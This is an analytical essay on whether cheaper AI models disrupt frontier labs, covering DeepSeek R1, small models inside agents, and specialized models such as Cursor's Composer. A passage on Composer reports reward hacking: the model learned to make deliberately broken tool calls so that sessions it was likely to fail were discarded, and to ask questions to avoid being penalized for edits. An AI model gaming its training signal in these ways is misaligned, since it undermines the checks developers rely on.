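Amodei considers V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. If a model cost $40 million, for example, an equally good one should cost about $10 million a year later, and a somewhat weaker one perhaps $5 million. By this reasoning, V3 was no cheaper than expected, and the novelty was that a Chinese company reached that point first.

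As the head of an incumbent, Amodei had reason to play down a cheaper rival, and his essay also argued for restricting chip exports to China. But Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind American laboratories in efficiency. If incumbents were making similar savings, V3's efficiency gave DeepSeek no lasting advantage. An entrant could still disrupt them if it were the only company willing to pass the savings on to customers.

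Amodei's forecast of what would follow was less convincing, since Chinese models were still close to the American frontier in 2026. He thought R1 "essentially replicates" o1, and that several companies could briefly build such models because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still cheap. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose.

The description of R1 as a replica supports the view that it was a fast imitation. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. DeepSeek could not simply copy the method, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. Whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models remains disputed. Either way, R1 offered o1's customers a very similar product, which makes it a sustaining entry in Christensen's terms.

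On the day of the sell-off, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the Jevons paradox to argue that cheaper AI would raise total demand. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that England burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If the price of AI falls by 90%, customers must use more than ten times as much for total spending to rise. Amodei instead expected companies to put any savings into training better models, which would increase demand for chips. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

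Nadella had an interest in this conclusion too, since Microsoft sells computing power. The argument is also about the size of the market, not who serves it. Demand for AI and chips could grow quickly while OpenAI lost customers to cheaper models, so a Jevons effect would be a better reply to Yu's concern about Nvidia than to a claim about OpenAI.

### The six questions applied to R1

**Did it start worse and cheaper?** R1 was cheaper per token than o1. It would have had to use about 27 times as many tokens to cost as much per task, and Epoch AI thought it might use fewer tokens than o1. It is harder to judge whether R1 was worse. The R1 paper gives scores for both models on ten benchmarks.

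| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| DROP | Reasoning about documents | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
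| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five benchmarks, mostly by small margins. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so R1 may look slightly better here than it was. Users also compared the models on Chatbot Arena, where people submit a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in rankings adjusted for answer length and formatting. The voters were not paying for the models and may not have been testing them on their own work, but they did not see R1 as an inferior product.

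R1 had weaknesses that mattered to businesses. According to DeepSeek, it could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, was poor at producing output in a fixed structure, and sometimes answered in the wrong language. DeepSeek also reported that R1 was better than V3 at software engineering, but not hugely so. R1 scored 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0 for V3 and 50.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than o1. Without the filter that DeepSeek used in its service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 9.0% for o1. A company running the downloaded model would have had to add its own filter.

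A business that needed tools or reliable facts could reasonably have considered R1 the worse product. But these weaknesses do not follow the low-end pattern, in which the entrant handles easy work and fails at hard work, so R1 does not pass the first test. It matched o1 on difficult mathematics and programming, the tasks customers bought reasoning models for, and fell behind on factual recall and convenience.

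Incumbents were still improving. The same paper includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. From GPT-4o to o1, the AIME score rose from 9.3 to 79.2. Scores also rose on work closer to ordinary business use, from 38.8 to 48.9 on software repairs and from 38.2 to 47.0 on factual questions.

R1's reception suggests that customers were not oversupplied with capability. V3 had been available for almost a month and was cheaper than R1, at a list price of $1.10 per million output tokens, but it was much weaker at reasoning, scoring 39.2 on the AIME. If people had mainly wanted a cheap model that was good enough, V3 should have caused the excitement. Instead, interest surged when DeepSeek offered something close to the frontier. This is evidence about attention, not purchases, and Amodei suspects that people were partly drawn by being able to see R1's reasoning. Still, nothing in the episode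 shows that o1's customers had more capability than they could use.

OpenAI had a large markup on o1, so it could respond to R1 by cutting its price substantially and still cover its running costs, although Christensen would expect it to hesitate to give up that markup. It did not hesitate for long. Within weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and was considering releasing some weights. By August 2025 it was selling the low-priced GPT-5-Nano, and by the summer of 2026 it charged less for Luna than DeepSeek had charged for R1 at launch. This response counts against disruption if OpenAI made a profit on these models, but we can't tell that from its prices alone.

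**Did the entrant move upmarket and keep its cost advantage?** R1 entered near the top of the market, so it had little room to move up. DeepSeek's advantage over other sellers was easy to copy because it had published its methods and weights and explicitly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs. Any company with enough GPUs could sell access to R1 without paying DeepSeek. Even the six small models helped competitors, because DeepSeek had built them from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

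Users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, 10.9 million times by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American. That count is cumulative, which favors a model released early in the year. DeepSeek had largely disappeared from public view since January, apart from a few product updates, CTV News reported. Meanwhile, rival open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 took much of its early lead, and DeepSeek had trouble holding its place even among low-cost suppliers as cheap AI spread.

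**Did incumbents lose revenue?** Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, which reflects investors' expectations, not sales. Nvidia also supplies both DeepSeek and the American labs, so its loss is weak evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's income. Epoch AI expected competition from DeepSeek to hurt American companies' profit margins, but thinner margins alone would not show disruption. Investors later valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each, so they evidently did not think R1 had ruined the business of selling frontier models.

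## Nvidia's proposal to build agents from small language models

DeepSeek's R1 was cheap but far too large to run on an ordinary computer. In June 2025, Nvidia researchers made the best-known argument for small models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) argues that these models should handle most of the tasks inside AI agents.

An agent here is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model picks a tool, such as a search engine or a code editor, the program runs the tool, and the model reads the result and picks the next step. One task can take dozens of model calls, and most agents send them all to the same large model. Belcak and colleagues think this wastes money because most of the calls are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format.

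"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that runs on a consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that put the limit at about 10 billion parameters, and the limit will rise as devices improve.

Nvidia, the authors' employer, sells the hardware that such agents would run on. Nvidia states on the project page that the views are the authors' own, but its *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* uses the same argument to promote its Nemotron models and NeMo software. Nvidia also sells chips for the data centers that run large models, so a shift to small ones could cost it sales as well as create them.

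### The three claims and the objections

Belcak and colleagues claim that small models are powerful enough for agents, better suited to them than large models, and cheaper.

To argue that small models are powerful enough for agents, Nvidia's paper lists some that match or beat larger ones on particular skills. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, equals 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. But some of the comparisons are with much older models. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which shows that small models are improving but doesn't measure how far they trail the current frontier. The examples also cover separate skills rather than whole tasks.

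The claim that small models suit agents rests on how agents use models. An agent's instructions limit the model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should suffice. The surrounding program also requires answers in one exact format, and a model trained only on that format should break it less often. Agents can easily combine different models, and developers can use the record of each call for training.

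Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few GPU-hours, and customers can run it on their own machines.

The objection Nvidia's researchers hear most is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even at a narrow task. They reply that studies of model size usually hold the architecture fixed and leave out fine-tuning, and that a small model can spend longer reasoning at little cost. They add that a large model's broader understanding matters little once an agent has broken a problem into simple pieces. But the agent has to break the problem down well, and many agents use a language model for that too.

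Belcak and colleagues concede more on centralization. A supplier with many customers can keep its GPUs busy, but a company with its own specialized model may leave a GPU idle for much of the day and has to pay engineers for maintenance. They say "the jury is still out" on this, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are *necessarily* more economical. They also accept that large models may keep their head start. Investment in cloud infrastructure reached $57 billion in 2024, ten times the market for access to the models it hosts.

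Belcak and colleagues invited critiques and promised to publish them. NVIDIA has posted one letter, an admiring one from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. Better criticism has come from later experiments.

### Converting an agent to small models

The paper gives a procedure for converting an agent that already works with a large model:

1. Log every call that does not talk directly to a person, including the prompt, the output and any use of tools. Encrypt the logs and remove details of where they came from.
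2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and strip out personal or confidential information.
3. Use clustering software to group the calls into recurring tasks, such as recognizing what a user wants or summarizing one type of document.
4. Choose candidate small models for each task by ability, license and memory requirements.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its task, or distil the large model into it. A method called LoRA keeps this cheap by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights alone.
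6. Retrain the small models from time to time, along with the router that assigns calls to them.

None of these steps specifies how accurate a small model must be before it takes over.

Belcak and colleagues also estimate how many calls small models could handle in three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Suited to small models | Harder for small models | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
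| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | Routine code, documents from templates | System design, debugging | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | Simple commands, template messages | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates a computer through its screen | Repeated click sequences | Changing screens, unexpected errors | 70% |

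They reached these figures by looking at the types of call each agent makes and judging which ones a small model could handle. They report no runs with small models and no counts of calls, so the percentages are informed guesses.

The percentages also refer to calls, not money. If 60% of calls move to a model that costs a tenth as much, and all calls are equally long, the bill falls by 54%. The 40% of calls that stay with the large model then account for 87% of the remaining bill.

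### Tests of small models inside agents

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, tried something close to this procedure on an agent that helps home-care agencies fill shifts. For each open shift, the agent uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano to make a yes-or-no decision about each caregiver, up to 1,000 at a time. Wang fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 11,621 recorded decisions. On new cases, the fine-tuned model agreed with the recorded decision 91.3% of the time. When Wang ran the same prompts through GPT-5.4-nano again, it agreed with its earlier decisions 72.7% of the time. A professional scheduler reviewed the 77 disagreements without knowing which model had made which decision, and sided with the fine-tuned model in 48.

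Fine-tuning was essential because the original Qwen3-8B gave unusable output in 23% of cases. A fine-tuned model half its size still did so in 12%. The successful model was somewhat too lenient, approving 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Wang estimates that 1,000 decisions would cost $0.19 to $0.38 with the small model and $1.90 to $7.70 with GPT-5.4-nano, depending on discounts for repeated prompts. But the small model's figures assume a GPU that is always busy. At 10% use, they would rise to between $1.90 and $3.80, and much or all of the advantage would disappear, as the objection about centralization predicts. Wang's model also undercut a low-priced incumbent product, GPT-5.4-nano, rather than the incumbent's best model, and had not yet gone into production.

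Nvidia has used fine-tuning in its internal assistant, which serves more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven sources, such as company policies or cafeteria menus, which is about as narrow as an agent's task gets. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the router's 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was 96% accurate and reduced the delay by 70%.

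Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested a wider range of calls, using hardware from an Nvidia grant. Their home-automation agent calls models to recognize the type of request, classify the action, command devices, plan automations and write code. They ran nine models on 280 cases, then tried three arrangements in a working installation. The agent succeeded in 39 of 43 cases when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 handled every call. It did equally well, at 28% of the cost, when Sonnet only planned automations and wrote code. It succeeded in 35 when local models handled every call. The one person who judged the results knew which arrangement was running.

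Commands to devices were this agent's most expensive calls but not its hardest. They accounted for 81% of the spending when Sonnet handled everything, because each prompt listed every device in the building. A local model with 12 billion parameters got 95.7% of the commands right.

That model is slightly above the 10-billion-parameter line, and the best all-round local model had 26 billion. The best model below the line scored 78.6% across all five kinds of call, against 95.4% for Sonnet. Some of the smallest models were also unsafe. One acted on 87.2% of requests for devices that the building did not have. In most such errors across the models, the model operated a different device that did exist.

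Replacing a large model with a small one without changing anything else can fail even on routine work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, a 2026 study of business agents, accuracy on one task fell from 97.3% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 75.0% with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. Adapting the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, let the small model match the large one at 8% of the cost.

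Small models do much worse when they have to run the whole agent. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 753 search and coding tasks by how long human experts needed for them, and compared Qwen models of 4 and 32 billion parameters. On tasks of up to six seconds, the smaller model reached 87% of the larger one's score in search and 92% in coding. On tasks of roughly 12 minutes to an hour, those figures fell to 25% and 17%. The larger model was not a frontier model, so the smaller model's gap to the frontier is probably wider.

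*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports such a gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long command-line tasks like configuring systems and repairing software. The best frontier systems complete 87.4% of the tasks, and the best small models complete 28.8%.

### The cost of a task with 15 calls

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 15 calls and fails if any call fails. A large model succeeds on 99.5% of calls and costs 10 cents a call. A small model succeeds on 97% and costs 1 cent. If calls fail independently, the large model completes the task with probability 0.995¹⁵, or about 93%, and the small one with probability 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%.

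Suppose also that someone detects every failure at the end and the agent starts over. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, of which (1 − *p*)/*p* fail.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| Chance of success | 92.8% | 63.3% |
| Cost per finished task | $1.62 | $0.24 |
| Failed attempts per finished task | 0.08 | 0.58 |
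| Total if each failure does $1 of damage | $1.70 | $0.82 |
| Total if each failure does $5 of damage | $2.01 | $3.13 |

The large model costs $1.38 more per finished task but averages about half a failed attempt fewer, so it becomes cheaper once each failed attempt causes more than about $2.75 of damage. For an employee who costs $55 an hour, three minutes spent sorting out a mistake costs that much.

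Actual failures can do far more harm than that. *WorkBench Revisited*, a 2026 test of workplace agents, includes Mistral Small 4, which costs only $0.006 per task. It completed 38.3% of the tasks, compared with 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and had harmful side effects at a rate of 44.3%. Retrying a task does not undo a side effect such as an email sent to the wrong person.

The price difference can also be small. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points and cost 2.7 cents more per task, or about 10 cents for each additional success.

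The assumption that calls fail independently is usually wrong. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents building on their own earlier work passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. If the small model's failures clustered like this, they would affect fewer tasks, and the model would finish more than 63% of tasks on the first attempt. But restarts would help less, because the model would be likely to fail again on a task it had already failed.

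Suvarna and colleagues found that a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 55.1% of single attempts on an easier set of command-line tasks. If every attempt at every task had that chance, five attempts would solve 98% of the tasks, but the model had solved only 84.0% after 32 attempts.

### What routing and checking change

Routing helps if the agent can predict which calls the small model is likely to get wrong. Suppose the small model handles 12 of the 15 calls as reliably as the large one. If the large model takes the other three, an attempt costs $0.42 and succeeds 93% of the time, so a finished task costs about $0.45. Routing is then cheaper than using the large model alone, however much damage a failure does, because both fail equally often.

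Developers can route calls in several ways. Kasnesis and colleagues chose a model for each kind of call in advance, which adds no overhead but can't account for a request that is unusually hard for its kind. A learned router reads each request and predicts which model can handle it. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the agent escalates to a large model if the answer fails a check. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, therefore includes escalation frequency among its measures, along with cost and success.

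Learned routers work well on some agent calls. *Switchcraft* (2026) used a small classifier to choose a model for each request that involved tools. It reached 82.73% accuracy, compared with 83.22% for the best single model, and cut the cost by 88%. A router trained mainly on ordinary chat reached 77.47% at a similar cost.

Whole tasks are harder to route, because it may be hard to tell from a short description how difficult a task will become. Alazraki and colleagues found that established routers did worse than the largest model or failed to save money, and often did both. They instead had each model write a short plan and chose among the plans by estimated cost and quality. This reduced total cost by 35% and slightly improved the results.

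If a perfect check followed each of the small model's calls, the agent could repeat only the failed calls instead of restarting the whole task. A finished task would then cost about 15 cents plus the cost of the checks. The small model would stay cheaper than the large one as long as each check cost less than about 9 cents.

A program can check the results of some calls with very little computation, for instance by running tests or validating a format. Other calls need a model to judge the result, and small models are poor at this. Suvarna and colleagues gave several models the same 32 attempts at each task and asked them to pick a successful one. Random choice would have succeeded 42.0% of the time and perfect choice 85.0%. The small models scored about 55%, and GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, scored 64.6%. The small models also overestimated their own chances of success, one of them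 by 38 percentage points, while GLM-5.2 did so by 13. A cascade that relies on a small model's confidence would therefore often fail to escalate when it should.

### Small models as assistants to frontier models

A frontier model can also keep control of the whole task and delegate only the easy parts. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a coding agent in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol plans the work, writes the code and decides what to delegate. Small models search the code, read files and run tests, then return short reports. On 50 long programming tasks, Sol alone solved 29 at $2.11 per task. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as its assistant, it solved the same number, and the spending on Sol fell to $0.70 per task. With a 2-billion-parameter assistant, small enough to run on a laptop, Sol solved 30 and the savings were almost as large.

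On their own, the same two assistants solved 5 and 0 of 30 tasks. The division of labor also depended on a short instruction telling Sol to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. Without it, Sol and the 2-billion-parameter assistant solved only 22 tasks. Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the small model. With Claude Opus 5.5, which does less routine work to begin with, the cost fell only to 69% of its original level. Delegating to the Qwen model also raised Sol's median time per task from 25 minutes to 38.

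Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found a similar limit when agents using OpenAI's Sol and the cheaper Luna had to rebuild programs from scratch. When Luna models explored and planned for a Sol model that led the team, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the additional cost. But when Luna models wrote the code, the team cost more than Sol alone and did worse.

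These results cast some doubt on the estimate for MetaGPT, which assumes that small models can write routine code. Kasnesis and colleagues also found their clearest gap between local and hosted models in code. But the local model kept up on ordinary Python and fell behind mostly on one framework's unfamiliar rules, so the estimate may still hold for standard code.

The frontier model can also finish its work before the task begins. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a cloud model writes the agent's program, and a local small model answers only narrow questions while the program runs. In the best case, adding the small model raised success on everyday app tasks from 45.8% to 60.7%, though some of the gain came from additional instructions.

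Small models can also direct larger ones. In *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025), Belcak and other Nvidia researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to coordinate tools and other models. It outperformed GPT-5 on three benchmarks at about 30% of the cost. On one of them, however, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps, so the system still relied on paid access to a frontier model.

### The six questions applied to small models

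Small models fit the start of Christensen's pattern better than R1 did, because they are clearly worse than frontier models at whole tasks and much cheaper to run. Incumbents were also still improving. *WorkBench Revisited* reports that the best agent's completion rate on the kind of office work businesses pay for rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% in 2026.

The evidence that frontier models have more ability than customers need differs between individual calls and whole tasks. A model with 2 billion parameters can search files, so a frontier model has more ability than that job needs. In *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025), Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant similarly argues that a model is sufficient once it can follow instructions in a limited field and use tools. But Sol alone failed 21 of Gu and Lin's 50 programming tasks, so customers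 with such work still have reason to pay for a better model. Christensen's customers buy a whole product, whereas an agent's owner can stop paying for excess ability on some calls and still pay for a frontier model on others.

Incumbents have already responded to some extent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends minor calls to its cheaper Haiku model by default, and OpenAI sells a cheaper model, Luna. Neither company has to give up customers to offer these models. The tests do not show whether the cheaper models are profitable.

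Small models show little sign of moving upmarket. They improve every year, but their disadvantage grows with the length and difficulty of the task, and frontier models keep taking on harder work. It is also unclear who the entrant would be. The small models in these tests came from several companies, including Google, which is an incumbent, and many were free to download. A company that gives a model away does not earn the higher margins that draw Christensen's entrants upmarket.

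None of the tests measures incumbents' total revenue, but Gu and Lin's figures show how much of it could be at risk. At market prices for the Qwen model, each programming task cost $0.81 in total. Qwen handled 64% of the calls but accounted for only about 13% of the cost. Sol's share of the spending stayed high, but the amount spent on it fell by two thirds.

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheap assistants make each task less expensive, and every task still needs some calls to Sol. If the Jevons effect led customers to run more than three times as many tasks, OpenAI would earn more than before. Even if it earned less, the small models would not have displaced Sol, because customers could not finish most of this work without it.

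## Models trained for one field: finance, medicine and coding

Small models did well inside agents largely because developers had fine-tuned them for one task. Developers can specialize large models too, and some have trained models for a whole profession. If specialization gives models of any size or price a lasting advantage, AI could split into many narrow products even without a low-end disruption. The earliest tests come from finance and medicine, and the most recent from programming.

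### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced a language model for finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 50-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch on text that was about half financial and half general. On five public financial tests, it had a higher average score than open general models such as BLOOM and OPT. The comparison did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the announcement.

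*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT. GPT-4 scored 76% on questions about the figures in company reports, while BloombergGPT scored 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better, 61 to 57, at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial contracts.

GPT-4 was probably far larger, so these scores do not isolate the effect of specialization. But they do show the problem Bloomberg faced, which is that a specialized model has to beat the best general model customers can get, not just general models of its own size.

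### Medical models against their general rivals

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning a general model, PaLM 2, on medical questions. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's previous medical model had scored 67.2%.

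Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), mostly at Microsoft, tested whether GPT-4 could do as well without medical fine-tuning. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, GPT-4 scored 81.7% with a plain prompt. They then added three techniques, which they called Medprompt:

1. For each question, a program finds five similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt.
2. Each practice question comes with a line of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier.
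3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

With all three, GPT-4 reached 90.2%, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It received medical material in the prompt rather than through fine-tuning. A hospital can reuse a prompt with the next general model, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% without the prompt.

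A cleaner test compares each medical model with the general model its developers started from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. The medical language models beat their base models in only 12.1% of the comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used prompts that happened to suit the medical model.

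Later results are better for specialization, at least among small models. Google's MedGemma, from July 2025, has 27 billion parameters and scored 87.7% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google says it scores within three points of DeepSeek's R1 at about a tenth of the running cost. In finance, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter *Fin-R1* on about 60,000 examples, many of them distilled from R1. It averaged 75.2 on five financial tests, compared with 78.2 for R1. Fin-R1 scored higher than R1 on the two tests on company reports and lower on the other three.

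Specialization let both small models approach the much larger R1 at low cost. That is a real benefit, but Bloomberg and Google had sought superiority in 2023. Newer general models also soon overtook R1. Exam questions with fixed answers are a poor guide to how a model would do in a clinic or a bank.

### Cursor's Composer

The strongest recent case for specialization comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor long relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding agents at low flat rates. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) calls an in-house model a strategic necessity for Cursor.

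Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) explains how the company trained its coding model Composer 2. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor trained it further on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model attempted each task several times with the same tools that customers' agents use.

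The first stage, extra training on code, seems to have helped the second, reinforcement learning. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more reward it later earned.

Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor launches Composer 2 AI coding model, based on Kimi K2.5*. The Decoder lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, and GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15. The scores below come from Cursor's report, with the developers' figures in parentheses where they differ.

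| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base on CursorBench, Cursor's own test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages, it gained 9 points by Cursor's measurement and less than 1 point by Moonshot's. Cursor reasonably explains that CursorBench draws on its engineers' real sessions, in which requests are short and vague and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. But because Cursor designed both the training and the test, it could also have ended up fitting one to the other.

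A test from outside Cursor supports a large gain. In April 2026, the makers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, tested coding agents on it. Composer 2 passed 57% of the tasks and Kimi K2.5 passed 18%, although they ran in different harnesses. When the agents also had the framework's documentation, Composer 2 rose to 71%, Kimi K2.5 rose to 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 43% to 75%, ahead of Composer 2. As with Medprompt, a general model could get some of the missing knowledge from its prompt.

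Composer 2.5, built on the same base, followed in May. In *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents.

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 65 | $4.82 |
| Composer 2.5, fast version | 62 | $0.44 |
| Composer 2.5, standard version | 62 | $0.07 |

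The fast version took 6.7 minutes per task and the standard version 9.3. Both times were quick, but Opus 4.7 at medium effort was faster, at 5.8 minutes. Almost all of the improvement over Composer 2, which had scored 48, came from one of the index's three tests, a set of hard software repairs on which the score rose from 12% to 47%.

### Where the advantage comes from

In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provided computing infrastructure for Composer, argue that a model's weights have finite capacity. They say that devoting all of that capacity to software engineering makes the model better at that work and cheaper to run.

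Composer supports the first half of this argument more than the second. It has as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, so it needs about as much computation per token. In the Next.js tests, Composer cost 2.8 cents per task and Kimi cost 1.8 cents. Specialization raised Composer's scores, but Cursor's low prices are due in large part to the efficient open-weight model it started from.

Training can still lower the cost of a task by making the model use fewer tokens. Cursor reduced the reward by a penalty of ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)), which grew with the length of the work, *x*. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, for example, the penalty is *x*/(1 + *x*), so going from one unit of work to two adds 0.17, but going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. The penalty thus pushed the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly but only weakly to give up on long ones.

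Private user feedback is harder for rivals to copy than an open-weight base model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and checks the new version for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

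These gains are modest, and training on such feedback can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model then learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have popular coding products too, so they could also learn from programmers' reactions.

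In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for specialization. They argue that general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous abstractions. For other fields, they propose building such abstractions, for instance as networks of facts and relationships, and training small models on exercises generated from them. A coordinating agent would divide difficult questions among these models.

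By this argument, programming should need specialized models less than medicine does, so Composer's success does little to support it. The o1-preview result also fits the argument poorly, because OpenAI had trained that model to reason in general, and the ability transferred to medical exams well enough to beat a model tuned for them. The argument could still hold for work that is less like an exam.

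### How quickly the advantage erodes

Because learning transfers between fields, each new general model can improve at medicine, finance and programming at once. The maker of a specialized model must either match those gains on its own or start again from a newer base model.

Developers of open models seem to return to a parent model more often than they build on its derivatives. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, traced which models on Hugging Face descend from which. For each derived model, they counted later models from the next 90 days that were built only on it (X), only on its parent (Z), or on both (Y). Their index is (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z), so X = 3, Z = 2 and Y = 1 give about 0.17. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53, so developers mostly went back to the parent. The average probably exaggerates this pattern,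 because a popular parent has so many descendants that almost any one of them will score low. The study also measures disruption in lines of descent, not in prices or customers.

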